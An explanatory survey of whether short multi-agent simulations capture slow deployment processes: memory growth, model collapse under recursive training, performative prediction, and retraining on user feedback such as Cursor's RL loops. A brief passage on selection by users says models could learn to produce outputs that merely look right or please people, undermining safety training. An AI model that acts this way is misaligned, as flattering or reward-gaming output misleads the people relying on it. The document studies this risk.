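# Slow processes in AI agent deployments and whether short simulations can represent them

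## What an hours-long agent simulation includes and what it keeps fixed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as by reading messages, looking up prices, placing orders, and writing to people or other agents. It works from written instructions and usually a stored memory of earlier work. Companies have begun to run these agents in groups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee and must coordinate with IT agents that open computer accounts and finance agents that set up pay.

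A multi-agent simulation puts a group of agents into an artificial environment and records what they do. Researchers use these simulations to look for problems before a deployment or to study how groups of agents behave. Most last minutes, hours or a few days. A deployed group may stay in service for months, while developers retrain the models, agents accumulate memories, one agent product displaces another, and the institutions that use agents rewrite their rules. Which of these slow changes a short simulation can represent depends first on what it includes.

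### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, and models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training and that determine what text the model produces for a given input. The weights stay the same however many requests the model answers, and change only with further training.

The context is the text that the model receives for one call, including instructions, the recent conversation and the results of tool calls. Its maximum length is called the context window. Each call starts from the text that the surrounding software sends. To carry information between calls, the software can write notes to a memory store, a database outside the model, and copy some of them into later contexts.

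In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks. They name the same three places where information can persist (the context, an external store and the weights) and criticize the literature for confusing a long context with lasting memory. A system with a very large context window still remembers nothing between sessions if every session starts blank. They also separate the model from its harness, the software that runs the loop, executes the tools and manages the memory. In their reading of the literature, the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish.

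An influential memory design comes from Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who put 25 characters into a small simulated town called Smallville. Each thing a character observes goes into a growing list, as a plain sentence with a time stamp. When the character has to act, the software scores every entry:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each entry on recency, importance and relevance, rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1, and copies into the context as many of the highest-scoring entries as fit. Recency falls by half a percent for every simulated hour since the software last retrieved the entry. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the entry is written, and relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the software starts a step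 called reflection. It asks the model what questions the latest 100 entries raise, gathers the entries that bear on them, and stores the model's conclusions as new entries. In Smallville this happened two or three times a day.

### How a run proceeds

A simulation connects several agents to a shared environment and runs them in a loop. In Smallville, the server sends each agent what is within its visual range. The agent's software stores the observation, retrieves related memories and prompts the model to decide whether to continue the day's plan or react. The model returns a sentence describing an action, such as making coffee. The server then turns on the coffee machine and starts the next step. When two characters talk, the model writes each reply only after the previous line is finished.

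Later systems vary the loop. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from Altera.AL, describes groups of agents in the video game Minecraft. Each agent runs separate modules for speech, planning and movement at the same time, so it can answer while it is still planning. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds each agent's instructions from a database at every turn. The instructions include the time and weather in New York, who is nearby, the agent's relationships and credit balance, its stored memories, and summaries of older conversations. The model can then act only through tool calls, made one after another from a catalog of more than 120 tools.

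### How long the known runs lasted

Wall-clock time is the real time a simulation takes to run, and simulated time is the time that passes in its world. Either can be longer than the other.

| Simulation | Agents | Wall-clock time | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville (*Generative Agents*) | 25 | several days | 2 days |
| Minecraft society (*Project Sid*) | 50 | over 4 hours | 12 game days |
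| Minecraft tax-law experiment (*Project Sid*) | 29 | 20 minutes | 1 game day |
| Emergence World (Akkil and colleagues) | 10 in each of 5 worlds | 15 days | 15 days |

Smallville took longer to run than the time it simulated. In the Minecraft simulation, four real hours covered twelve game days, a ratio of 72 to 1, but the agents talked and acted in real time, so the twelve days contained about four hours of conversation. Emergence World ran continuously, with its clock synchronized with New York time. It is by far the longest of these simulations, and it covers one twelfth of a six-month deployment.

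Fast variables settle within hours. In one Minecraft run, 49 agents collected objects for four hours, and the number of different objects they had found between them leveled off at about 320, a third of all those in the game. Slow variables change over weeks or months, so they look constant in a short run. In most deployments, these include model weights, market shares and company rules. Whether a quantity will settle during a run is not always obvious in advance. *Project Sid* followed the spread of a joke religion from 20 priests in a 500-agent run. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, so the run shows the direction of the change but not where it ends.

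### Why most runs are short

A hypothetical firm hands its purchasing to 200 agents. Each agent stays in service for 180 days and handles 200 interactions a day, where an interaction is one exchange with a supplier or colleague and the decision that follows. That makes 36,000 interactions per agent and 7.2 million for the firm.

The model calls within an interaction mostly run in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. If an interaction takes a minute and the agents work in parallel, simulating the whole period takes 36,000 minutes, or 25 days, even if the simulation skips all idle time and no agent waits for another. A four-hour run covers 240 interactions per agent, a little more than one day of the firm's activity.

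Cost is another constraint. In 2023, Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars on tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, to simulate 25 agents for two days. Prices have changed since, but cost still shaped the 2026 run. Akkil and colleagues used the "Fast," "Flash" and "mini" variants of commercial models because running ten agents with so many tools for so many days on the flagships would have cost too much. Simulating the purchasing firm for 180 days would take 72 billion tokens and cost $72,000, assuming 10,000 tokens per interaction and a price of one dollar per million tokens.

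A company could afford that once. But a single run is weak evidence, because a model's output varies between runs and small differences affect later conversations. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of social simulation with language models, sets minimum criteria even for exploratory work. These include that a pattern should hold across different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), reworded prompts and a change of model. Running two conditions ten times each would cost the firm $1.44 million with just one model.

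Running a simulation for longer leaves less budget for repeating it, and published studies show this trade-off. *Project Sid* repeated its 20-minute tax experiment four times per condition but based its account of the 500-agent society on a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but report one representative run per world and make no statistical claims about the models. Park and colleagues compared weaker versions of their agents without rerunning the simulation. They interviewed every version using the same accumulated memories, because separate simulations would have diverged into different states.

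### What stays the same during a run

Most conditions in these simulations stay as the experimenters set them at the start. None of the experiments retrained a model midway. The set of agent designs also barely changes. In Emergence World, agents could die for lack of energy and the others could vote to create new ones, though no world gained a new agent in 15 days. Nothing in the set-up regularly replaced poor designs with copies of good ones, the way a firm does when it renews one software contract and cancels another.

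Tools and rules can change during a simulation if the designers build a procedure for changing them. Agents in Emergence World could write new tools and submit them to a vote, and two were added to the registry. They could also amend their constitution with 70 percent approval. In the Minecraft tax experiment, an election manager collected the agents' opinions, put amendments to a vote and updated the law at the ten-minute mark. A control condition kept the law fixed, which let the experimenters attribute the change in tax payments to the amendment. Because the experimenters set the timetable, the experiment doesn't show how long a real council would take to reach that vote, or whether it would hold one.

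These simulations mostly leave out people and organizations. Emergence World takes in live weather and news, but its ten agents have no effect on either. No simulated town here has a purchasing manager who gradually stops checking orders, or a supplier who learns what phrasing gets a higher price accepted. Reid and colleagues also concentrate on what passes between agents, though they acknowledge that real deployments include people as supervisors and team members, which can change the risks.

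Memory is the slow variable that does change during a short run, but it starts near zero. Each Smallville character began with a one-paragraph biography, and the agents in Emergence World began with no record of past events. Such a run therefore represents an agent's first days of work, whereas by day 120 a purchasing agent has had 24,000 interactions.

Four slow processes will act on the firm before its 180 days are over:

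- The provider retrains the underlying model, partly on text that agents wrote and partly on how users responded to them.
- Each agent's memory store fills.
- The firm and its competitors drop the agent designs that do badly and buy more of those that do well.
- The firm and its suppliers change spending limits, approval steps and contract terms in reaction to what the agents do.

### Warnings about short tests

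Akkil and colleagues make the fullest case against short tests. They argue that a small bias in an agent's tool use, style or risk tolerance can compound over weeks to months through accumulating context, memory drift and feedback from other agents. A model that behaved well for an hour may then behave quite differently after weeks, and until someone measures the difference, researchers cannot confidently apply results from short tests to deployed agents.

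The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence presented for it covers only 15 days and comes from the company that built the platform. One finding also suggests that long runs may be less necessary, since the five worlds had visibly diverged within the first week. There is good evidence that hours can be too few, but how many weeks would be enough remains open.

Park and colleagues listed the short timescale as one limit of their own evaluation and called for observation over longer periods. Taillandier and colleagues expect inconsistencies over extended runs wherever an agent's identity and long-term state depend on text retrieved from memory. Reid and colleagues advise testing in stages, starting in simulation and gradually increasing the exposure to real consequences.

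### Calendar days, interactions and generations

These warnings are stated in days and weeks, but a process can also advance with the number of interactions or generations. A generation is one full round of retraining or selection, however many days it takes.

Smallville's memory uses two of these clocks. An entry's recency value decays with simulated time, so an entry that isn't retrieved keeps 79 percent of that value after two days and would keep 3 percent after 30 days, before rescaling. Reflection occurs once enough important events have accumulated, regardless of how long that takes. If a researcher advanced the calendar faster without adding events, entries would fade further between reflections, and the agents would behave differently for a reason unrelated to age.

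For the purchasing firm, suppose that the provider issues new weights every 90 days and that management reviews the agent designs every month.

| Slow process | Clock | In 180 days | In a four-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | generations | 2 | 0, unless the experimenters retrain a model |
| Filling of memory | interactions per agent | 36,000 | 240 |
| Selection among designs | generations | 6 | 0, unless the run includes reviews |
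| Change of rules and habits | mostly calendar days | 180 | one sixth of a day |

A four-hour simulation is too short for both memory and selection, but by very different amounts. For memory, it is too short by a factor of 150. Running the interactions back to back narrows this gap, provided they are as varied as real ones, because a month's worth takes 100 hours at one minute each. Selection needs only six rounds, but each round must include enough purchases to distinguish a good design from a lucky one.

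Rules are hard to simulate in a few hours because many of them depend on calendar time. Faster model calls do not shorten the wait for a quarterly committee meeting or a contract's 60-day notice period, so a simulation can only treat that time as having passed. Events can change some of these timings, as when a costly mistake brings forward a meeting.

Retraining is the slowest of the four processes in calendar time, but it has the fewest steps. A laboratory that can retrain a small model overnight can run through the firm's two generations in two nights. Whether the provider's large model would change in the same way as the small one is a question about scale, which waiting 180 days would not answer.

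## Retraining on text written by earlier models

The purchasing firm's agents receive new weights twice in 180 days. What each retraining does to them depends on the text the provider trains on, and agents now write part of that text. The loop has four steps:

1. Agents publish text, such as product descriptions, tender notices and answers on a trade forum.
2. A crawler, a program that copies web pages, collects this text along with everything else it finds.
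3. A developer filters the copies, adds them to a training corpus (the body of text a model learns from) and trains a new model.
4. Companies switch their agents to the new model, and those agents publish in turn.

Much of what a purchasing agent writes is never published, because emails to suppliers stay private. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out that people and institutions select, correct and reuse machine-written text, and that what they keep becomes future training data. A corpus is therefore not a random sample of what agents wrote. A provider may also train on users' reactions to its agents, a loop separate from retraining on public text.

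### Refitting a bell curve on its own samples

The simplest model of the loop replaces the language model with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and here it represents the variety in a model's output. The first model's mean and variance are those of n values drawn from the true curve. The second model's are those of n new values drawn from the first model, with the old values discarded.

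The variance shrinks because the computed mean is at the center of whichever values came up. The values are closer to this center than to the true mean, so the average squared distance comes out too small, by a fraction 1/n on average. After k generations:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each generation loses one percent of the remaining variance, so half of the variance is gone after about 69 generations. How long that takes depends on how often the developer releases a model.

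| Release interval | Time until half the variance is lost | Loss in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.7 years | 5.9% |
| 90 days | 17 years | 2.0% |
| 180 days | 34 years | 1.0% |

Larger samples slow the loss in proportion. With a million values per generation, halving the variance takes about 693,000 generations.

Statisticians usually correct the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that this keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in every run still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a loss of 10 percent followed by a gain of 10 percent leaves only 99 percent. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant while the rest shrink. Without the correction, the same effect makes the variance in a typical run shrink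 faster than the average, halving after about 34 generations when n = 100.

Suresh and colleagues also apply the loop to word frequencies. If one generation's sample lacks a word, the next model cannot produce it, and the word is lost permanently. Rare words tend to disappear first. A word that occurred m times in the original corpus survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/k). After two generations, this lower bound is 39 percent for a word that occurred once and over 99 percent for one that occurred ten times.

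These slow rates assume that each model fits its data almost perfectly. *ForTIFAI* (2025) compares two Gaussian loops, one with exact estimates and one with random noise added to the estimates. The noisy loop lost the tails of the distribution much sooner. Training a neural network adds errors of its own, so the 17 years in the table shouldn't be read as a forecast.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

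Early research on language models used the same kind of closed loop. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, replacing the training data each time with the previous model's output, and found that the rare parts of the original distribution disappeared first. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, which avoided collapse. This is closer to what developers do, because old web crawls remain available.

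*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes a Gaussian model that is repeatedly refit on a growing pool of data, when the developer cannot tell real data from generated data. The pool starts with only real values. Each round adds a batch in which some fraction comes from the current model and the rest from the true distribution, and the model is then refit on the whole pool. If no real data arrives after the start, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its initial value. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, so its errors move the estimate less.

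If each batch contains a fixed share of fresh real data, however small, the estimates converge to the truth. As long as less than half of each batch is machine-made, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, but stays larger by a constant factor. When the machine-made share exceeds one half, convergence slows sharply. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 90 percent of each batch is machine-made, and about 10^15 times as much at 99 percent.

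A simulation stopped after a few generations can also show error rising in a process that eventually improves. In one simulation that began with 20 real values and added ten per generation, the error rose before it fell whenever the machine-made share exceeded about 65 percent. At 90 percent, it rose by a quarter before falling.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a small image generator on mixtures of photographs and its own pictures. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever the mixture included some new photographs, but never without them. When a large share of the mixture was machine-made, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest their simple training method may be responsible.

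*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves a related result that doesn't depend on the bell curve. A training loop fed only by its own output ends up producing a single value. If an outside source keeps supplying even a small share of the samples, the long-run average matches that source, though the samples are noisier than direct draws from it. The proof assumes that every model fits its data exactly and doesn't establish how fast the process runs.

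### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about whether a loop has collapsed partly because they define collapse differently. Suresh and colleagues use the term when a parameter such as the variance shrinks to zero or to a few possible values. Turgeman and Tirer use it when a loop's estimates fail to converge to the truth. By their definition, accumulation without fresh data is a collapse even though its error stays bounded. Earlier studies of accumulation counted bounded error as success.

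*Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes collapse in which error grows without limit from collapse in which variance shrinks to zero. It analyzes a Gaussian loop in which each generation draws a larger sample than the last and discards the old one. The distance from the true curve settles at a finite value, so there is no collapse in the first sense. The variance still goes to zero unless the sample size grows faster than linearly. As the formula above shows, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With linear growth, these fractional losses get smaller, but their sum still grows without limit.

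*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a 2025 position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which argues that the term "model collapse" covers several distinct definitions. Which definition is used matters in practice. For example, a purchasing agent could keep estimating average prices correctly while its proposals narrowed to the same few well-known suppliers, and an accuracy test would not detect the change.

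### How much new text is machine-written

Because the share of machine-written text has such a large effect in theory, its real value matters. The available estimates count different things.

| Text | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New English web pages | April 2025 | 74.2% contain some machine-written text |
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | at least 13.5% processed with a language model |
| Peer reviews at several AI conferences | 2023–2024 | 6.5% to 16.9% of the text substantially modified |
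| United Nations press releases | late 2024 | about 14% of the text |
| Corporate press releases | late 2024 | up to 24% of the text |

Liu and Han cite the web figure from the company Ahrefs, which ran a detector over 900,000 pages. Liapis and Panagopoulos collected the others from earlier studies. All the figures are at least a year old, so the current shares are probably higher.

The 74.2 percent web figure can't be used as the machine-made share in Turgeman and Tirer's formula. A page with one machine-written paragraph counts the same as one written entirely by machine, so the share of machine-written words must be lower, by an unknown amount. The figure also covers only newly found pages, while a training corpus includes years of older ones.

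How much filtering helps also depends on the detector. Turgeman and Tirer call reliable detection an open problem, but their theory suggests that even a mediocre detector would help. Suppose 90 of every 100 new texts are machine-written, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly discarding 5 percent of the human ones. That leaves 18 machine-written and 9.5 human texts, so the machine-written share falls from 90 to 65 percent. Halving the error then takes about 2.7 times as much data instead of 32 times, though the developer has discarded most of the texts. This assumes the detector's mistakes are random. If the human texts it discards are mostly unusual ones, it removes variety the developer wants to keep.

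### Eight models trained on each other's text

Real corpora contain text from many models, and some models contribute far more than others. Liu and Han tested whether the largest contributor pulls the other models toward its style. They used eight open models from six organizations, with one to three billion parameters each. In each generation, every model continued short snippets of human text, writing at most 128 tokens each time. Liu and Han then mixed the results into a pool of 2,100 texts and trained every model on the whole pool, always starting from its original weights. The retrained models wrote the next generation's texts.

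In the basic version, all eight models contributed equally to the pool. Other versions gave Microsoft's Phi-2 a share of 28, 50 or 90 percent. Liu and Han chose Phi-2 because its text initially differed most from the others', which would make any pull toward it easiest to see. One version gave half the pool to SmolLM2 and another gave half to Qwen3-1.7B. Two others filled a quarter and half of the pool with human text. Every version ran for five generations. The versions with human text ran once, and the rest ran twice with different random seeds.

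With equal shares, the rate of the 20 most frequent function words, such as "the," "of" and "and," fell gradually from 211 to 78 per thousand words over five generations. Words grew longer, and late in a text the models often strung together loosely related terms. At least 94 percent of each model's four-word sequences were distinct throughout, so the models did not start repeating themselves.

Liu and Han ran one equal-share version for five more generations, and the change leveled off:

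| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words per 1,000 | 211 | 154 | 115 | 95 | 83 | 78 | 74 |

About 70 percent of the total decline happened in the first two generations. If a commercial release worked like one of these rounds, the purchasing firm would see most of the decline in its 180 days. The Gaussian loop with 100 values would have lost only 2 percent of its variance by then. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but sampling error alone clearly doesn't explain such a fast change.

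Function words declined because the experimenters generated text with two penalties that make a model less likely to reuse a word, and function words are the ones repeated most. When Liu and Han ran a variant without the penalties, the rate rose from 302 function words per thousand to 339 by the fourth generation. The models also began to repeat themselves, and a filter for repetitive text rejected about half of their output. The same models thus drifted in opposite directions depending on a setting that a company can change in a minute. Any laboratory loop meant to represent a deployment would need to use the same generation settings as the deployed agents.

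### Delay and departure

Two groups of models can differ because one has drifted further along the same path or because they have taken different paths. Liu and Han separate the two cases as follows:

1. A separate language model, which stays unchanged, converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. The average vector of 800 texts gives each model's position in each generation.
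2. The positions of a model in the equal-share version, joined in order from generation 0 to 5, form its reference path.
3. For the same model in another version, they find the point on the reference path closest to its position at generation 5.
4. The distance along the path, from that point to where the reference model stood at generation 5, is the delay. The distance from that point to the model's actual position is the departure.

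Delay and departure don't add up to the total separation because the path bends, so a third term makes up the difference. In one run with Phi-2 at 90 percent, the total was 24.6 (in thousandths of the distance measure), the sum of 19.2 for delay, 8.0 for departure and −2.6 for the bending term. Two runs with equal shares also differ by chance, so Liu and Han subtract the delay and departure measured between such runs. That leaves 19.1 for delay and 7.3 for departure, a split of 72 to 28.

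The lag converts the delay into generations. The table gives results after five generations, with both runs shown where there were two. "Delay share" is delay as a percentage of the total delay and departure left after subtracting the chance difference.

| Pool | Lag behind equal shares, in generations | Delay share |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 50% | 0.75 and 1.28 | 54% and 57% |
| Phi-2 90% | 2.66 and 2.48 | 72% and 64% |
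| SmolLM2 50% | 0.07 and 0.50 | 6% and 11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B 50% | none (slightly ahead) | not given |
| 25% human text, 37.5% Phi-2 | 1.54 | 96% |
| 50% human text, 25% Phi-2 | 2.43 | 98% |

Phi-2 never drew the other models closer to its own text than equal shares did, and when it wrote 90 percent of the pool, they ended up farther from it. Its main effect was to slow their drift. Phi-2 changed little when it trained mostly on its own writing, so it kept filling the pool with text typical of an earlier generation. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool, it drifted as fast as it did with equal shares, and the other models didn't slow down. This explanation rests on only three dominant models, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's own rate of drift from that of how predictable its text is.

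Human text slowed the drift without changing its direction. When half the pool was human text, the models still used fewer function words in each generation. They reached 119 per thousand after five generations, about where the equal-share models had been after two. If human text only delays the drift, researchers could simulate the loop without it and correct only the speed. The evidence for this is a single run at each of two shares of human text.

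The size of the lag also depends on the measure. Measured by function words, the runs with Phi-2 at 90 percent were only about one generation behind, and even two equal-share runs differed by 0.65 of a generation. A different finding depended on the encoder, the model that turns text into vectors. With the encoder Liu and Han mainly used, the spread among the eight models was unchanged, but with another, the models converged strongly.

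Two other studies that Liu and Han discuss found that models which learn from each other converge. Vu and colleagues (2025) continued training each model from its previous weights for fifteen generations, and Wang and colleagues (2025) connected the models to a shared memory. The influence of other models could accumulate in both studies, but Liu and Han restarted from the original weights each time. They conclude that convergence on a dominant model probably requires influence that accumulates. Restarting may also help explain why the drift leveled off, since every generation started with what the model had learned from its original training data. Whether the purchasing firm's provider continues from its last model or trains a new one from scratch could therefore matter more than the supplier's market share.

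### Networks of models that train on each other

The eight models all trained on the same pool. In practice, a developer may learn from one competitor's output and hardly encounter another's. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe this as a network in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*. In each round, every model retrains on its own real data plus synthetic data from the models linked to it. The weight of each link sets how much of the receiving model's synthetic data comes from the sending model.

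The paper's stability condition applies near a resting state, where another round of retraining changes nothing. Each model has an amplification factor, which measures how strongly a disturbance in the text it receives alters the retrained model. For the condition to hold, the product of the factors and link weights around every closed chain of models must be less than 1. Suppose provider A passes on 1.2 times any disturbance from B, and B passes on half of any disturbance from A. The product is 0.6, so the disturbance fades even though one of the links amplifies it. If B passed on 0.9 instead, the product would be 1.08 and the condition would fail. The condition can also fail when every chain's product is below 1.

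The full condition combines all the chains into a single number, r, which must be below 1. Near the resting state, each round eventually reduces a disturbance to a fraction r of its size or less. As a rough guide to what two releases could show, at most about a quarter of the disturbance remains after two rounds if r is 0.5, but about 80 percent may remain if r is 0.9. Outsiders can't calculate r for commercial models, because it depends on internal properties of each provider's training.

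The theory also limits how different the models can remain. In the simplest case, every model learns equally from all the others and fits its training mixture exactly. The variance between models then falls to a quarter of the variance between their real datasets if half of each model's training data by weight is synthetic, and to one hundredth if 90 percent is. Loosely connected groups of models keep more of their differences.

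Wei and colleagues tested these predictions on toy data and on four image generators, each producing 10,000 pictures per round. Larger synthetic shares reduced image quality in every network they tested, and denser links generally made the models more alike. Shorter cycles lessened the damage with images but could worsen it with the toy data. They ran each image experiment only once and did not test language models. The theory also assumes that a resting state exists and that the models start near it, which is hard to establish while providers keep changing their models.

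### What laboratory loops leave out

Data filtering is the largest omission. Liu and Han discarded only very short or repetitive texts. A commercial developer can also remove duplicates, favor trusted sites and reject poor writing, and a text that has lost most of its function words would be easy to detect. Developers also add machine-written text deliberately. Wei and colleagues mention Microsoft's Phi-3, a small model that relies heavily on text from larger models and performs well for its size. Drift measured on lightly filtered text may therefore be much greater than drift in a commercial corpus. Filtering could also hide a slow loss of variety, because well-written but increasingly similar texts would pass.

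The human text in these loops is fixed or artificially clean. Liu and Han drew new excerpts each generation, but all from the same existing collection. Real human writing includes new events, products and expressions that no earlier model knew, which would give the models something to learn. It may also become less independent of the models over time, and some of the fresh human text that the theories rely on may already carry their style. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a preprint reporting that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release.

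Many loops also use far more machine-written text than a real corpus is likely to contain. This makes the drift visible within a few generations, but nobody has established how to use the result to estimate drift at realistic proportions of machine-written text. Liu and Han's models were already trained, and each made one pass through 2,100 short texts in each generation. A commercial release may instead involve a new corpus, a longer training run, and text from agents that call tools and negotiate, which is unlike the short continuations in the experiment.

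Finally, the network architecture stays the same in every generation of Liu and Han's loop, whereas a provider may change it between releases. A new architecture can fit the same corpus better, which reduces the fitting error that speeds up collapse, or it can introduce errors of its own. A laboratory could measure how sensitive the drift is to such a change by switching between existing architectures partway through a loop, but it couldn't use this test to predict the effect of an architecture that the provider hasn't yet built.

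## Retraining on how users respond to deployed agents

A provider can also improve its agents by training them on how users respond, without collecting public text. It records what people do with each output, such as keeping it, rejecting it or complaining, and trains the next version to produce more of what people kept. At the purchasing firm, the record might show which orders a manager approved unchanged and which offers a supplier accepted.

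Deployed agents change how users behave, so each version helps create the data that the provider uses to train the next one. How this feedback loop develops depends on how strongly and how quickly users react.

### When repeated retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also change whatever they think the bank looks at, such as their number of open credit lines. The bank retrains its model on the changed data, and the applicants adjust again.

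A model is stable if retraining on the data it has brought about gives the same model back. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, is the most that the slope of the loss (the error that training minimizes) can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit.
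- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. When γ is large, error rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a small change in the data barely moves that best model.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the distance to it:

distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × starting distance

Suppose the purchasing firm's agent forecasts the price of a part, and suppliers can infer the forecast from its offers. Their quotes average $10 plus 90 cents for every dollar of the forecast. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the fraction is ε, or 0.9. The stable forecast is $100, because it leads to quotes averaging $100. A first forecast of $60 leads to quotes averaging $64, and the retrained forecast of $64 leads to quotes averaging $67.60. The gap to $100 shrinks by a tenth each round, falling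 from $40 to just under $4 after 22 rounds. If suppliers added $1.10 for every dollar of the forecast instead, the forecast would keep climbing.

The table converts the number of rounds into calendar time for two retraining intervals.

| Fraction left after each round | Rounds for a tenfold reduction | At 5 hours per round | At 90 days per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 20 hours | 1 year |
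| 0.9 | 22 | 4.6 days | 5.4 years |
| 0.99 | 230 | 48 days | 57 years |

The five-hour column is too optimistic if people react more slowly than the provider retrains. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that the standard theory assumes people have finished reacting before the next round of retraining. Drivers may settle into new routes within hours of a change in navigation software, but loan applicants may take years to work out what a bank's model rewards. A "stateful" version of the theory handles gradual reactions by letting each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the model.

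In the price example, suppose suppliers move a fifth of the way toward their eventual quotes each round, and the forecast and quotes both start at $60. The fraction of the gap left after each round rises from 0.9 to 0.98, so shrinking the gap tenfold takes 114 rounds instead of 22. At five hours per round, that is 24 days instead of 4.6. Convergence is slower because the provider retrains before the suppliers have finished adjusting.

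A stable model can still be a bad one. At $100 the agent's forecast is correct, but the firm pays $100 for a part that suppliers first quoted at $64, because the loss measured only accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best achievable one when people react weakly, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where the convergence condition still holds.

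Some retraining loops have no stable point. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. An agent that sends an order to a manager only when its risk score exceeds a certain level has such a threshold.

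The theorem is harder to apply to a language model, whose loss doesn't have the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without that condition by changing the assumptions about how the data respond. There is also no measured value of ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded how real data change across a series of deployed models, partly because such an experiment could be very expensive or unethical. The theory therefore can't give the number of retraining rounds for a commercial agent.

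### Selection by users as a form of training

In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer gives a model's outputs scores, called rewards, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that a developer can end up doing this without defining a reward. If users share only the outputs that worked, and the developer trains the next model on what they shared, the update points in the same direction as RL with a reward of 1 for shared outputs and 0 for the rest.

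The test of the loop used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 puzzles in each of three domains: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and pushing boxes to target squares. In each generation, the model attempted every puzzle and a program discarded the wrong answers. The next generation trained on the correct answers from all generations so far, using only the shortest plan when a puzzle had several. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196 percent for blocks and boxes and by 401 percent for rovers, with most of the gain in the first three generations. The later models also found longer plans, which in the blocks domain ran to about 35 steps, compared with about 20 at first.

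Model collapse did not appear in these five generations, and Corrêa and colleagues suggest that selection may delay or prevent it. But their "user" was a program that always recognizes a correct answer. Real users also keep outputs that only look right or please them, so the model would learn to produce more of these. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such an implicit reward could work against a model's safety training.

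### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, an AI coding company, has retrained a model on its customers' responses. The model, Tab, suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance earns −0.15. Making a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent.

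The training method needs users' reactions to the current version's suggestions, so Cursor must release each version before it can compute the next update. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both changes are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

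Composer, Cursor's agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe its loop:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards.
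3. It calculates how to adjust the weights and applies the change.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and collection starts again.

One round of retraining takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving them to different users at the same time. Edits survived in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delay fell by 10.3 percent. These are Cursor's own figures, and its post omits the number of users, the length of the test and the margin of error.

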